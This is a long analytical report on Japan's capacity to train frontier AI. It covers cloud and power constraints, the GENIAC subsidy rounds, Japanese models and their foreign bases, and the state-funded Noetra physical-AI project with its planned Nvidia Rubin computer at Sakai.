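American companies run a large share of the cloud computing in Japan. Amazon announced in January 2024 that it would invest ¥2.26 trillion there by 2027, mostly around Tokyo and Osaka. That April, Microsoft promised $2.9 billion over two years and Oracle more than $8 billion over ten. Google has had its own data centre at Inzai, in Chiba prefecture, since 2023.

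These sums cover buildings, networks and ordinary servers as well as accelerators, and none of the four companies publishes how many accelerators it has in Japan. If Amazon spent a fifth of its investment on AI servers at $40,000 per H100-equivalent, it would get about 74,000 H100-equivalents, more than double the total for the Japanese-owned machines counted above. The true share could be much higher or lower than a fifth. Much of the capacity also runs finished models for customers, and operators spread the accelerators that do this across many buildings, which makes them less useful for a single large training run.

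Renting accelerators from an American operator is often the quickest way for a Japanese developer to get a few thousand modern chips, when they are available. But the operator decides who gets them, sets the price, chooses which regions receive new chips first and can suspend an account. It usually manages its servers with software that engineers in the United States maintain and control.

Because the buildings are in Japan, the government has some power over them. The local subsidiaries must obey Japanese law, and in an extreme case a ministry could try to seize the equipment. But it would lack the credentials and control software needed to run the servers as a cluster. Japanese engineers could probably wipe Nvidia machines and install their own software, as owners of such hardware do elsewhere, but custom chips such as Google's TPUs would be of little use without the company's help. After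 a seizure, American suppliers would be unlikely to bring their best equipment to Japan.

### Electricity

Japan has enough power stations to supply a frontier-scale data centre, but getting that much electricity to one building is much harder than generating it. The computers for the 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the earlier table need about 310 megawatts, or nearly 400 with cooling and other losses. Japan's summer peak demand is around 160,000 megawatts.

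Most Japanese data centres are near Tokyo and Osaka, close to their customers and to the main internet exchanges. Around Inzai, the most crowded area, developers have reported waits of five to ten years for a large new grid connection. The grid company may have to find land for a substation, dig tunnels for high-voltage cables and order transformers that take years to arrive. Some developers also reserve capacity for projects they may never build, which lengthens the queue.

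A data centre in an old factory can avoid the wait for a grid connection, because the site may already have a large one. SoftBank bought part of Sharp's display plant at Sakai for about ¥100 billion in 2025, after Sharp stopped making television panels there. It planned to open a data centre of about 150 megawatts in the existing buildings during 2026. If a fifth of that power goes to cooling and losses, and the chips are as efficient as those planned for Colossus 2, the site could run around 140,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the capacity SoftBank Corp. had in July 2025. Filling the building with chips will therefore take far longer than getting the power.

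SoftBank's other large site is at Tomakomai in Hokkaido, where it planned to open a data centre in fiscal 2026 with 50 megawatts from renewable sources. The company says it could expand the site to more than 300 megawatts. METI agreed to pay up to ¥30 billion of the initial ¥65 billion cost because the government wants data centres away from Tokyo and Osaka in case of an earthquake. On the same assumptions as for Sakai, the first phase could run about 48,000 H100-equivalents and a 300-megawatt site about 290,000.

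Neither SoftBank site has enough planned power for a 400-megawatt cluster. SoftBank could in theory split a training run between them, but they are more than 1,000 kilometres apart, and training over that distance needs special methods and very fast links. A government that needed the cluster quickly would do better to look for another large factory or a retired power station with its grid connection intact.

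The government also wants new data centres to be built where there is spare power. Grid companies publish maps of places where they can connect large users quickly, and a five-year, ¥210 billion programme that starts in fiscal 2026 will pay up to half the cost of some factories and data centres that run on low-carbon electricity. Training suits remote sites better than most other computing because no users are affected by a few milliseconds of extra delay to Tokyo.

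Grid companies are worried because official forecasts show electricity demand growing, after two decades in which it mostly stagnated or fell. In January 2025 the national grid coordinator, OCCTO, forecast that new data centres and chip factories would add about 7 gigawatts to peak demand by fiscal 2034, enough for 18 clusters of the size above. That figure could prove too high if projects are cancelled, because the grid companies base such forecasts partly on applications. In its February 2025 energy plan, the government expects total generation to rise from 985 terawatt-hours in fiscal 2023 to between 1,100 and 1,200 in fiscal 2040.

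The plan relies on nuclear power for about a fifth of that, compared with less than a tenth in 2023. Japan had 54 reactors before the 2011 Fukushima disaster and shut them all down in the years after it. By early 2026 operators had restarted 15, including the first of the seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which supplies Tokyo. Thirteen of the 15 are in western Japan, so Sakai and the Kumamoto chip plants are in the regions with the most nuclear power. Western Japan can send only a few gigawatts of surplus electricity to Tokyo or Hokkaido, because the two halves of the country run at different frequencies and the converters between them can carry no more.

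Hokkaido depends in particular on the restart of the 912-megawatt third reactor at Tomari, which its utility plans for 2027, after finishing a new sea wall. The prefecture's governor consented in December 2025. The island has plenty of wind but only a narrow link to the main island, and its grid must supply both Tomakomai and Rapidus's factory, about 25 kilometres away. A chip factory may lose weeks of work if its power fails for a moment, whereas a training run can pause when power is short and resume from its last saved state.

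## GENIAC and the companies that train Japanese models

Japan's Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) subsidises companies that are learning to train AI models. METI and NEDO have run it since February 2024, and it has helped pay for computing for about 69 model projects. The largest from-scratch training run for which a Japanese team has published figures used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.2 percent of a frontier run in late 2026. Japanese companies built the largest models they released in 2026 from Chinese ones.

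### How a project gets its computing time

A company seeking GENIAC funding must first find a source of chips. Under METI's guidance for the fourth round, applicants must negotiate with a cloud company themselves and state the type of chip, the period, the price and how far the talks have progressed. Reviewers judge whether the arrangement is realistic and whether the model is worth building. NEDO then awards the grant, which covers only contracts signed after the award date.

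Large companies get half of their costs back and small ones two-thirds. A project normally lasts six months. METI's plan for 2026, published in January, allows up to a year for a team that trains a model from scratch and also tests it with a customer, if a panel of outside experts agrees.

GENIAC applicants may not buy computing time from public research institutes or national universities, which rules out ABCI. In the first round, they could spend the money only on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to 秋元 (2025), in the METI presentation *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*. Later rounds allowed other providers. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, chose Sakura Internet for its fourth-round project (Telecompaper, *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*). METI also subsidised Sakura's GPUs, so the state is helping to pay for both the GPUs and their rental.

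Recipients must publish what they learned in a technical blog or a talk, as far as they can without giving away secrets. They don't have to release the model, its code or its data. METI also runs a Slack group for developers, seminars with foreign engineers, and events where developers meet possible customers.

| Round | Development period | Model projects | Share paid to small / large companies |
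|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–August 2024 | 10 | Fixed grant / half |
| 2 | October 2024–April 2025 | 20 | Two-thirds / half |
| 3 | August 2025–March 2026 | About 23 | Two-thirds / half |
| 4 | July 2026–January 2027 | 16 | Two-thirds / half |

The fourth-round total comes from METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), and the third-round total is METI's overall total of 53 minus the first two rounds. The table leaves out GENIAC's separate grants for robot models and for data. For data, METI planned to pay up to ¥500 million for each project that works out how to prepare factory data for AI, and normally up to ¥1.5 billion for each new dataset.

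The early rounds had a modest budget. In the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget, the government set aside ¥29 billion for AI developers' computing and data, compared with ¥157 billion for building AI computers in Japan, according to another METI presentation (杉之尾). The first round reportedly cost about ¥8.4 billion.

In GENIAC's first round, METI capped the standard allocation at 50 servers with eight H100s each for six months, though a team with an unusually ambitious plan could ask for 100 servers. At 35 percent utilisation, these allocations provide about 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger is about a ninth of the computation Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B the same year. The 2026 plan sets a budget for each round but no ceiling for a single project, so one company could in principle receive much more if it could pay its own share.

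### From general models to narrow ones

METI describes the first round as building developers' basic strength, and most of the money went to general language models. From the second round, it wanted models for practical use. NEDO's list of third-round projects, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*, includes models to assist surgeons, interpret satellite images, write control programs for factory machines and check facts. In the fourth round, ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company that previously worked on language models, is working with a used-car dealer to build an agent for car mechanics, according to PR Times' *ABEJA Selected for Fourth Phase of NEDO's 'GENIAC' Project* (2026).

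Robots and vehicles are taking a growing share of GENIAC. Turing, which develops self-driving cars, announced its fourth GENIAC selection in May (Turing, 2026). In September SB Intuitions, SoftBank's model developer, won support for a model trained on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data to control two-armed factory robots (SB Intuitions, *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択*, 2026).

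Adapting models to particular industries is reasonable industrial policy, because Japanese factories have a lot of data that American developers lack. It does less to build Japan's latent capacity for frontier AI, because a team that adapts a model to car repairs learns about car repairs and fine-tuning, but not much about keeping a very large training run stable.

### Models trained from scratch

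The table lists the main models that Japanese teams have trained from scratch and whose size and training data are public. The last column applies the formula from the first section (6 × parameters × tokens).

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | GENIAC money | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B (2024) | Preferred Networks | 100 billion | 2 trillion | Round 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | National Institute of Informatics | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | Round 1 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
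| Sarashina2-70B (2024) | SB Intuitions | 70 billion | 2.1 trillion | No | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Stockmark-2-100B (2025) | Stockmark | 100 billion | 2 trillion | Round 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

LLM-jp, an open project led by the National Institute of Informatics, publishes its models, data and mistakes. Its GENIAC training run shows why experience matters. Early on, the team took a setting from Meta's Llama 2 paper for the optimizer, the program that adjusts the model's parameters. The model learned too slowly, and the team had to restart with a smaller value. When GENIAC's six months ended, the model had been trained on only about a fifth of its data, so the education ministry paid for the rest of the training.

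SB Intuitions turned its 70-billion-parameter model into a mixture of experts with about 460 billion parameters and was working on one with a trillion, according to CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*. NTT trained tsuzumi 2, a 30-billion-parameter model, from scratch without GENIAC and released it in October 2025. The model is small by current standards, but it runs on a single GPU, which suits companies that want to keep their data in-house.

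Preferred Networks has also moved to smaller models. Its current generation, PLaMo 3, has up to 31 billion parameters. Stockmark, which sells business research tools, aims for accuracy on Japanese commercial documents. These are sensible products for companies of their size, but they mean that the companies' from-scratch training runs did not keep growing as frontier runs did.

METI counts it as a success that 100-billion-parameter models from GENIAC beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on Japanese tests in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so the result is little evidence of Japan's current position.

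### Rakuten's model and DeepSeek

On 17 March 2026 the online retailer Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC had paid part of the training cost in its third round. Rakuten (2026) said it had developed the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community" but did not name the base model.

Within days, users found signs that Rakuten AI 3.0 was based on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. A configuration file released with Rakuten's model contained the label "deepseek_v3", according to Coinlive. The two models also match in total parameters (671 billion), active parameters (37 billion) and the length of text they can handle. Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's licence, and it added a notice only after the discovery, according to KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model*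 (2026).

Rakuten AI 3.0 is very likely DeepSeek V3 with additional Japanese training. The configuration file is weak evidence on its own, because a developer can copy a published design and still train the model from scratch. The licence notice is stronger evidence, since Rakuten would probably not have needed one for parameters it had trained itself. Rakuten's wording is also consistent with taking another developer's model and training it further.

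Rakuten's fault was its lack of disclosure, since GENIAC accepts this kind of work. METI's fourth-round guidance allows projects to continue the pre-training of an existing model from any country. Only fine-tuning, a lighter step, has to start from a Japanese model. Rakuten had earlier disclosed that its RakutenAI-7B used a model from the French company Mistral, as the model description hosted by NVIDIA shows.

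Other companies name their foreign base openly:

- Sakana AI built its first large language model, Sakana Namazu, on Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- Sakana Namazu Small, released in November 2026 with GENIAC support, starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano.
- Fujitsu developed Takane with the Canadian company Cohere, from Cohere's Command R+.

Such models can be treated as national ones even when their origins are disclosed. 王 (2026) reports in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？* that the Japanese government plans to choose domestic AI models for the Self-Defense Forces, and that Sakana AI's is a candidate. The Digital Agency is testing "domestic foundation models" for civil servants. Its *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes them as models developed in Japan, which leaves open whether a Chinese model with further training in Tokyo would count.

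### Why the starting point matters

Continued training takes much less compute than training from scratch, which is how GENIAC developers came to work on very large models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that trained it on another 200 billion tokens of Japanese would add 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, or a little over 1 percent. Ubitus, a cloud-gaming company in GENIAC, said it planned to develop a 405-billion-parameter model for tourism on 256 H100s over six months. At 35 percent utilisation those chips could process about 580 billion tokens, less than 4 percent of what Meta used for a model of the same size, so the plan made sense only if someone else had already done most of the training.

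A team that starts from a released model skips the parts of training that Japan has practised least. It doesn't have to choose a design, decide how to mix trillions of tokens of data, predict a large model's behaviour from small experiments, or rescue a training run that goes wrong after two months. But it also inherits whatever the original developer put into the model. Sakana AI can run Moonshot's Kimi on Japanese machines without sending data to China, but it would struggle to prove that Moonshot's training had left no unwanted behaviour in the model.

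A downloaded model is useful for reaching a fixed level of capability. Its developer cannot take it back, and Japanese engineers can keep improving it after foreign companies stop publishing their models. To match the frontier, Japan would need people who can train models from scratch, because a downloaded model soon falls behind.

DeepSeek V3 also suggests that a shortage of chips, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for Japan's position. V3's final training run used only about one and a half times as much computation as that of LLM-jp-3 172B, released the same month, yet V3 was among the best models in the world and LLM-jp-3 was not. One reason is that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while LLM-jp-3 uses all 172 billion, so DeepSeek could train on seven times as many tokens. DeepSeek had also done far more experiments beforehand, and the figure for the final run excludes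 the computation they used. Japanese teams had enough computing for one run of about this size but had not learned to train as capable a model with it.

On 26 October 2026, Sakana AI announced its first models trained from scratch, provisionally called Sawara, with a small one due in spring 2027 if all goes well (Sakana AI (2026)). Its chief executive, David Ha, said that Japan's AI sovereignty requires the ability to pre-train a model, adapt it to Japanese values, and combine it with the world's frontier models. Sakana had been selling products based on the last two skills and now wants to learn the first. The company says that AI agents will help plan the pre-training experiments, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026). If that works, agents could make up for some of a small team's inexperience, although every other developer can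 use them too.

### How the models compare with the frontier

Japanese models compare best with current rivals in translation. In October 2026 Preferred Networks released PLaMo 3 Translate, a 31-billion-parameter model for 53 languages. Its average score on four translation tests was higher than those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型* (杨, 2026). It costs ¥14 per 100,000 characters of input, much less than its competitors charge. This is a strong result for a model trained from scratch in Japan, but a narrow one, because a specialised model can beat a much larger general model at its own task without being able to write software or prove a theorem.

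No public 2026 test seems to compare a Japanese model with the current leading American models on general reasoning. Rakuten tested its model on Japanese culture and history, graduate-level questions, competition mathematics and following instructions, but compared it with other models that focus on Japanese. At least two of those models were also built on foreign ones, one on OpenAI's gpt-oss and the other on QwQ, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

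The scores in Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) are more useful because they show what Japanese training added to an American model. Sakana compared its model with two that Nvidia had finished itself, one of the same size and one four times as large. The averages below are calculated from all 25 tests it lists.

| Test | Namazu Small | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
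| Average of 25 tests | 60.1 | 50.2 | 56.2 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 73.5 | 29.3 | 36.1 |
| LLM-jp LongBench (long Japanese texts) | 86.0 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| JMLE (Japanese medical licensing exam) | 92.0 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Japanese SimpleQA (facts from memory) | 8.0 | 9.2 | 24.9 |

Sakana greatly improved the model's ability to search the web and work from documents. It did not improve the model's recall of facts, even Japanese ones, which depends mostly on pre-training and model size. So at least one Japanese team is good at the later stages of training. But Nemotron 3 Super is a mid-sized open model far from the frontier, so beating it shows little about how far Sakana is behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

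Namazu, the larger Sakana model, should be much closer to the frontier, but it owes most of its ability to Moonshot.

### How many people can do this

Nobody publishes a count of people in Japan who have run large training jobs, so this estimate multiplies the number of organisations by the size of their teams. Perhaps 10 to 15 Japanese organisations have carried out runs of more than 10²³ FLOP, either from scratch or from a released model. If roughly 5 to 20 people at each set up, monitor and repair the run, the total is 50 to 300 people. The table lists only three teams that have trained from scratch above 10²⁴ FLOP, which suggests 15 to 60 people. There may be nobody who has done so in Japan above 10²⁵ FLOP, though some people have probably worked on larger runs abroad.

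Headcounts at the big companies can overstate how many people are able to lead a large training run. Rakuten's AI team had grown to 1,000 people by the end of 2025 and had "thousands" of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025). Most of these staff presumably build services on top of models. They would be useful in a national project, but few could lead a run on 50,000 accelerators.

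Developers and officials mostly describe the limit as a shortage of computing. METI created GENIAC because start-ups had the ambition and ability but could not secure enough chips or data. Chips are also partly priced in dollars, so the ministry lets applicants budget for a fall in the yen. Ha responds to the shortage differently. He has called foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history, and said that a Japanese company with limited resources should not copy what others do. Ting Cai, who heads Rakuten's AI team, also puts low cost first. These choices may be right for their companies, but Japan cannot gain experience with very large training runs if its best developers have good reasons to avoid them.

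### Whether GENIAC spreads its money too thinly

The argument for concentrating the money on one model is that it could have been trained with far more compute. At $3 per chip-hour, ¥29 billion would have rented about 64 million H100-hours. A single run using all of them at 35 percent utilisation would have reached about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and far more than any Japanese model has used. Instead, the ministry divided the money among dozens of teams, several of which built models of similar size on similar data.

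In practice Japan could not have done this in 2024. The run would have needed some 15,000 H100s for six months, and SoftBank's newest cluster had about 4,000. Chips also cost more to rent than they do now, and part of the budget was for data. More importantly, there was no team to give the money to. LLM-jp had to restart a run on a few hundred accelerators because of one bad setting, and the same mistake on 15,000 would have cost tens of times as much for each day it went unnoticed.

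The argument for small grants is that they create such teams, and some evidence supports it. Turing and ABEJA have taken part in several rounds, so their engineers have had repeated chances to learn. The University of Tokyo used its first-round grant to recruit members of the public, who competed in groups to train small models before a combined team built a larger one from scratch. At a GENIAC event that METI wrote up, a developer named Kinoshita said that the number of people working on language models was growing.

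That defence was strong in 2024 but has weakened since. A team learns a great deal when it moves from one server to 400 H100s, but much less from a third or fourth project at that scale, particularly if the project adapts a finished model to one industry. The chip failures and network delays of a frontier run hardly appear at GENIAC's scale. The state has already paid for a broad base of teams and would now gain more from giving a few of the best ones ten or twenty times as much computing.

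Outside GENIAC's ordinary rounds, Preferred Networks is lending the engineers who built PLaMo to Noetra, and its chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, will lead model development there, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). So few people have trained a large model from scratch that a national project can hardly be staffed without taking them from their current employers.

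## Noetra and the one-trillion-yen national model project

The state is trying to concentrate on one family of models through Noetra, the company borrowing Preferred Networks' engineers. The industry ministry will provide up to ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years, more than 30 times what it set aside for AI developers when GENIAC began. The money will fund a foundation model for robots and factories, and a computer to train it.

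### The founders and their investors

SoftBank Corp., NEC, Sony and Honda founded Noetra in 2026 under the name Japan AI Foundation Model Development. *Japanese Giants Unite to Build the Brain Behind the World's Machines* (Oramas, 2026) reports that the companies wanted a trillion-parameter model to control robots, vehicles and factory systems, with all the training data kept in Japan. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, previously led development of the Sarashina models at SoftBank.

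According to Noetra, 44 companies and organisations, including its four founders, had invested in it by July 2026. They include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, three steelmakers, the three largest banks and the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron. Preferred Networks, Rakuten and Sakana AI, which train their own models, have also bought shares. The founders together own a majority, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. None of the 42 main investors that Noetra has named is a state body, so the government's influence comes from its contract with the company.

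### A research contract instead of a subsidy

NEDO invited proposals for the state's project, FRONTia, in March 2026 and gave applicants a month to respond. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026) required each proposal to cover all the work and allowed requests of up to ¥383.4 billion for the first year. The whole budget for that year was ¥387.3 billion, so NEDO evidently meant to choose one winner. On 30 June it chose a joint proposal from Noetra and AIST.

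Noetra develops and supplies the models. AIST leads more exploratory research with 13 institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, in areas such as computer vision, speech and robotics.

FRONTia is commissioned research, so NEDO pays its full cost, whereas GENIAC pays only part of a company's costs. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the project's basic plan, gives two reasons for the full funding. A private Japanese company could hardly afford the GPUs alone, and foreign trade controls could determine whether a general-purpose Japanese model has a market at all. The second reason presumably means that few customers will pay for a Japanese model while better foreign ones are available, but many would need it if another government cut off the supply.

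The ¥1 trillion is a ceiling. NEDO's first contract runs only to March 2028. A panel of outside experts will judge every year whether the project should continue, and METI plans quarterly check-ins. NEDO reserves the right to cut the budget or stop the work after it has begun, so even the first two years' money is not guaranteed, although The Next Web describes it as locked in.

If Noetra and AIST receive the full amount, about ¥613 billion will remain after the first year, or about ¥153 billion for each remaining year. IDC thinks the large first payment is mostly for infrastructure. The money comes from government bonds that finance Japan's move to a low-carbon economy, which is why the official plans emphasise energy-efficient models and applicants had to submit plans for cutting emissions.

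### What physical AI means

Physical AI is AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it, for example by controlling a robot, a car or a production line. One kind, called a vision-language-action model, might take in camera images, force-sensor readings and an instruction to put a gearbox on a pallet, and produce the movements of a robot arm.

A "world model" predicts what will happen next, such as whether a gearbox will slip if a robot's gripper closes more slowly. Developers can use a good one to let robots practise in simulation and to generate examples of situations that nobody has filmed. If the model's predictions are poor, the robot learns habits that fail on a real factory floor.

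METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) presents Noetra's model as a base for other companies' work. A developer adapts it to an industry, and a manufacturer then adapts the result to its own machines using its own data. Noetra's model can also generate artificial training data for smaller models. METI wants 80 percent of the state-supported companies deploying physical AI to use Noetra's models in one of these ways by fiscal 2030.

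### Why robots and factories

Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI or other developers of the most advanced general models, according to Asia Times. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report, says this is because American and Chinese companies are spending so much on frontier models that it is increasingly hard for Japan to catch up. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, acknowledged at the project's launch that Japan still had difficulty competing with the best models, according to GENIAC's event report (2026).

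The more positive argument is that Japanese factories can record data that foreign competitors cannot download, such as how a worn bearing vibrates or how hard a gripper should squeeze a part. Anyone can collect text from the web, but it has little of this information. Akazawa, the industry minister, also expects useful data from elderly care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan has a strong need for robots, too, because its workforce is shrinking, and METI wants 10 million in use by fiscal 2040.

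Tamba told Reuters that this was a "last chance" for Japan in AI, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*. The data advantage exists only if companies share their data, and many of Noetra's investors compete with one another. Fanuc and Yaskawa, for example, both sell industrial robots. IDC warns that companies may withhold their most valuable data, or supply it and then demand a model suited to their own products, which could leave Noetra with a compromise that suits nobody.

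METI's layered design avoids some of this conflict, because a manufacturer can reserve its confidential data for the version it trains privately. But the more data manufacturers withhold, the less Noetra's base model will differ from foreign ones.

Noetra will also have to compete with Nvidia, its own supplier. In the week of the launch, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki committed to building on Nvidia's open robot models, according to IDC. All three are Noetra investors and can use both companies' models, but Noetra will have to offer something that Nvidia's models lack.

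Noetra's work would add to Japan's latent capacity for frontier AI even though it focuses on robots. Its first product is a language model, and training it takes much the same skills as training a chatbot. The planned computer could train models for robots or chatbots.

### From a language model to a model of physical space

The roadmap has three stages. The table combines Noetra's own goals with the targets that METI and NEDO have set.

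| Due | Noetra's goal | Official target |
|---|---|---|
| From fiscal 2026 | A reasoning model with advanced Japanese | Match the open models that Japanese companies commonly use |
| Fiscal 2028 | An "omni-modal" model for text, images, video and audio | By March 2029, reason about all of these and generate training data for other models |
| Fiscal 2030 | "Real-world native AI" that understands space and physical properties | By March 2031, combine physical information with the other kinds in its reasoning |

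METI also expects at least one model every fiscal year. The first is therefore due by the end of March 2027, so the schedule did not require a release by December 2026. The Next Web gives fiscal 2027 for the first model, probably because Japan's fiscal 2026 ends in calendar 2027.

The first target is modest by world standards, since the open models that Japanese companies use are mostly American and Chinese ones that trail the frontier. Matching them with a model trained from scratch would still be a large step for a Japanese team. NEDO's selection criteria included whether applicants' staff had enough experience of training from scratch, but did not require Noetra's model to start that way. After the confusion over Rakuten's model, Noetra should state the origin of its parameters when it releases them.

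The public plans contain no benchmark scores. In April, METI left the fiscal 2026 performance target to the selection committee and the fiscal 2028 target to later panels. NEDO will review the targets every year to keep up with progress elsewhere. Fixed scores for 2031 would soon be useless, but without published scores, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Noetra has passed a review on merit.

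### The computer at Sakai

Noetra plans to build a computer with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, the generation after Blackwell. According to NVIDIA (2026), it will also have 13,750 Vera CPUs and 140 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Each rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, so the computer will need about 382 racks. Links within a rack are fast enough for its accelerators to work almost as a single machine, and Nvidia's Ethernet equipment will connect the racks.

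Construction should begin in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Rubin racks were due to reach volume production in the second half of 2026, so their design will be nearly two years old when the computer starts. It will still be by far the largest AI computer in Japan, unless someone builds a larger one first.

Neither Noetra nor Nvidia has published a price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* estimates that the racks will cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, based on quotes of $5 million to $7 million each. The state's first-year funding of about $2.4 billion is near the middle of that range. NEDO generally pays only for costs that arise and fall due within the contract period, and the first contract ends three months before the computer is due to start. Noetra will therefore have to either get the contract extended or pay for most of the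 equipment before running a full training job on it.

快科技 reports that the site is in Sakai, but the announcements do not make clear whether Noetra's computer will go into SoftBank's 150-megawatt data centre there. If it does, it will use nearly all the building's planned power, so treating the two projects as separate capacity would be double counting.

Nvidia describes the data centre as Noetra's, while 快科技 reports that the government will buy the chips with state money. Both can be true if Noetra orders the equipment and NEDO pays. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026), the special terms for Noetra's part of the project, covers the cost of buying or renting machines but leaves ownership to the agency's standard contract. NEDO also funds research at Rapidus and owns the equipment there, so it will probably own any machines that Noetra buys with FRONTia money.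 Any that Noetra rents from a company such as SoftBank will belong to that company.

Ownership of the computer affects Japan's latent capacity because, if NEDO owns it, the state could reassign it to another project without seizing private property or, as it would at ABCI, displacing thousands of researchers.

The computer is mainly for training FRONTia's models. Nvidia expects organisations across Japan to gain access as the site expands, but has not said when or under what rules. A machine built mainly for one developer would avoid the queues and one-week limits that make ABCI awkward for large training runs.

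### Training before June 2028

Until the new computer is ready, Noetra will use machines run by "Japan-based providers", which it has not named. SoftBank is the obvious candidate, because its president, Junichi Miyakawa, has promised to supply Noetra with AI infrastructure.

Noetra must therefore produce its models for fiscal 2026 and 2027 on borrowed or rented machines. The omni-modal model is due by March 2029, which leaves at most nine months on the new computer. Engineers usually need some of that time to find faulty parts and tune the network. A delay of six months at Sakai would leave almost no time for a large training run before the deadline, unless Noetra had done most of the work elsewhere.

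### About 100 engineers to start with

Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026, according to another event report by GENIAC (2026). It intended to hire and train many of them before assigning them to four groups working on language models, omni-modal models, world models and longer-term research. Many are on loan from the founders, other investors and AIST. Preferred Networks says that Daisuke Tanaka, who leads the development of its PLaMo models, is among those moving to Noetra.

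A hundred people is enough for a serious attempt, since a run needs only a few dozen with direct experience of training at scale. Noetra may struggle to find even that many in Japan. It plans to train recruits before assigning them, which suggests that many will learn on the job while the company tries to deliver its first model.

Noetra can pay well for the people it needs because NEDO, which normally reimburses salaries from a fixed scale, can cover the actual pay of people who earn more than the scale's maximum. AIST's half of the project also brings in researchers from abroad. Shinji Watanabe and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University lead its work on speech and AI agents. They add research expertise, but keeping a training run going in Osaka is a different job from advising the project from Pittsburgh.

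Engineers on loan may return to their employers when the project ends, or earlier if a yearly review goes badly. That would break up the team, but the engineers' skills and experience would stay at companies in Japan.

### Who will get the models

Noetra will release its models' weights, the parameters learned in training, in stages. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a summary of the winning proposal, promises a release "within Japan" before the project ends, intended for Japanese model developers and companies that use AI. This is narrower than the releases by DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models anyone in the world can download, though Nvidia calls Noetra's models "open".

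Noetra will also have to follow the revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, according to 快科技. Japan uses this law to control exports of sensitive technology. Exports of model weights are hard to control because weights are files, and once hundreds of companies have copies, one careless or dishonest employee could send them abroad.

Japanese companies normally keep the patents and software rights from research that the state commissions. NEDO has suspended that rule for Noetra's part of FRONTia and will own the rights itself, because it wants the model to serve as shared infrastructure. The contract covers software, databases and know-how, so NEDO could probably claim the model's weights, although the contract does not name them.

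An exception in the contract could undermine this aim. The organisation that made an invention can apply for a "priority" licence, normally for up to five years, during which NEDO will not license the invention to anyone new. NEDO can refuse an application if it gives reasons. If it approved one for an essential part of the model, other companies could have the weights but be unable to use them fully.

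### A third option built on American chips

Tamba wants to bring together Japan's scattered AI research and give the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). The Next Web objects that Japan has handed the entire computer system to one American supplier, Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the launch audience that Japan "should not outsource its national intellectual capital".

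IDC argues that Japan relies on Nvidia for computing but is trying to keep ownership of the data and the models. It therefore considers both the praise for an all-Japanese achievement and the complaints about dependence too simple. The distinction is useful because depending on foreign computing carries different risks from depending on foreign data and models.

Tamba gives the example of a factory that runs on a foreign AI model and has to stop when a change in foreign law cuts off access. A Japanese model would remove that danger even if it ran on Nvidia's chips, because chips already installed in Japan would keep working. The factory could also stay on the version it had tested, whereas a foreign company can change or withdraw an online model at any time. A downloaded Chinese or American model would give the same protection, but the factory would have to trust how the foreign developer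 had trained it.

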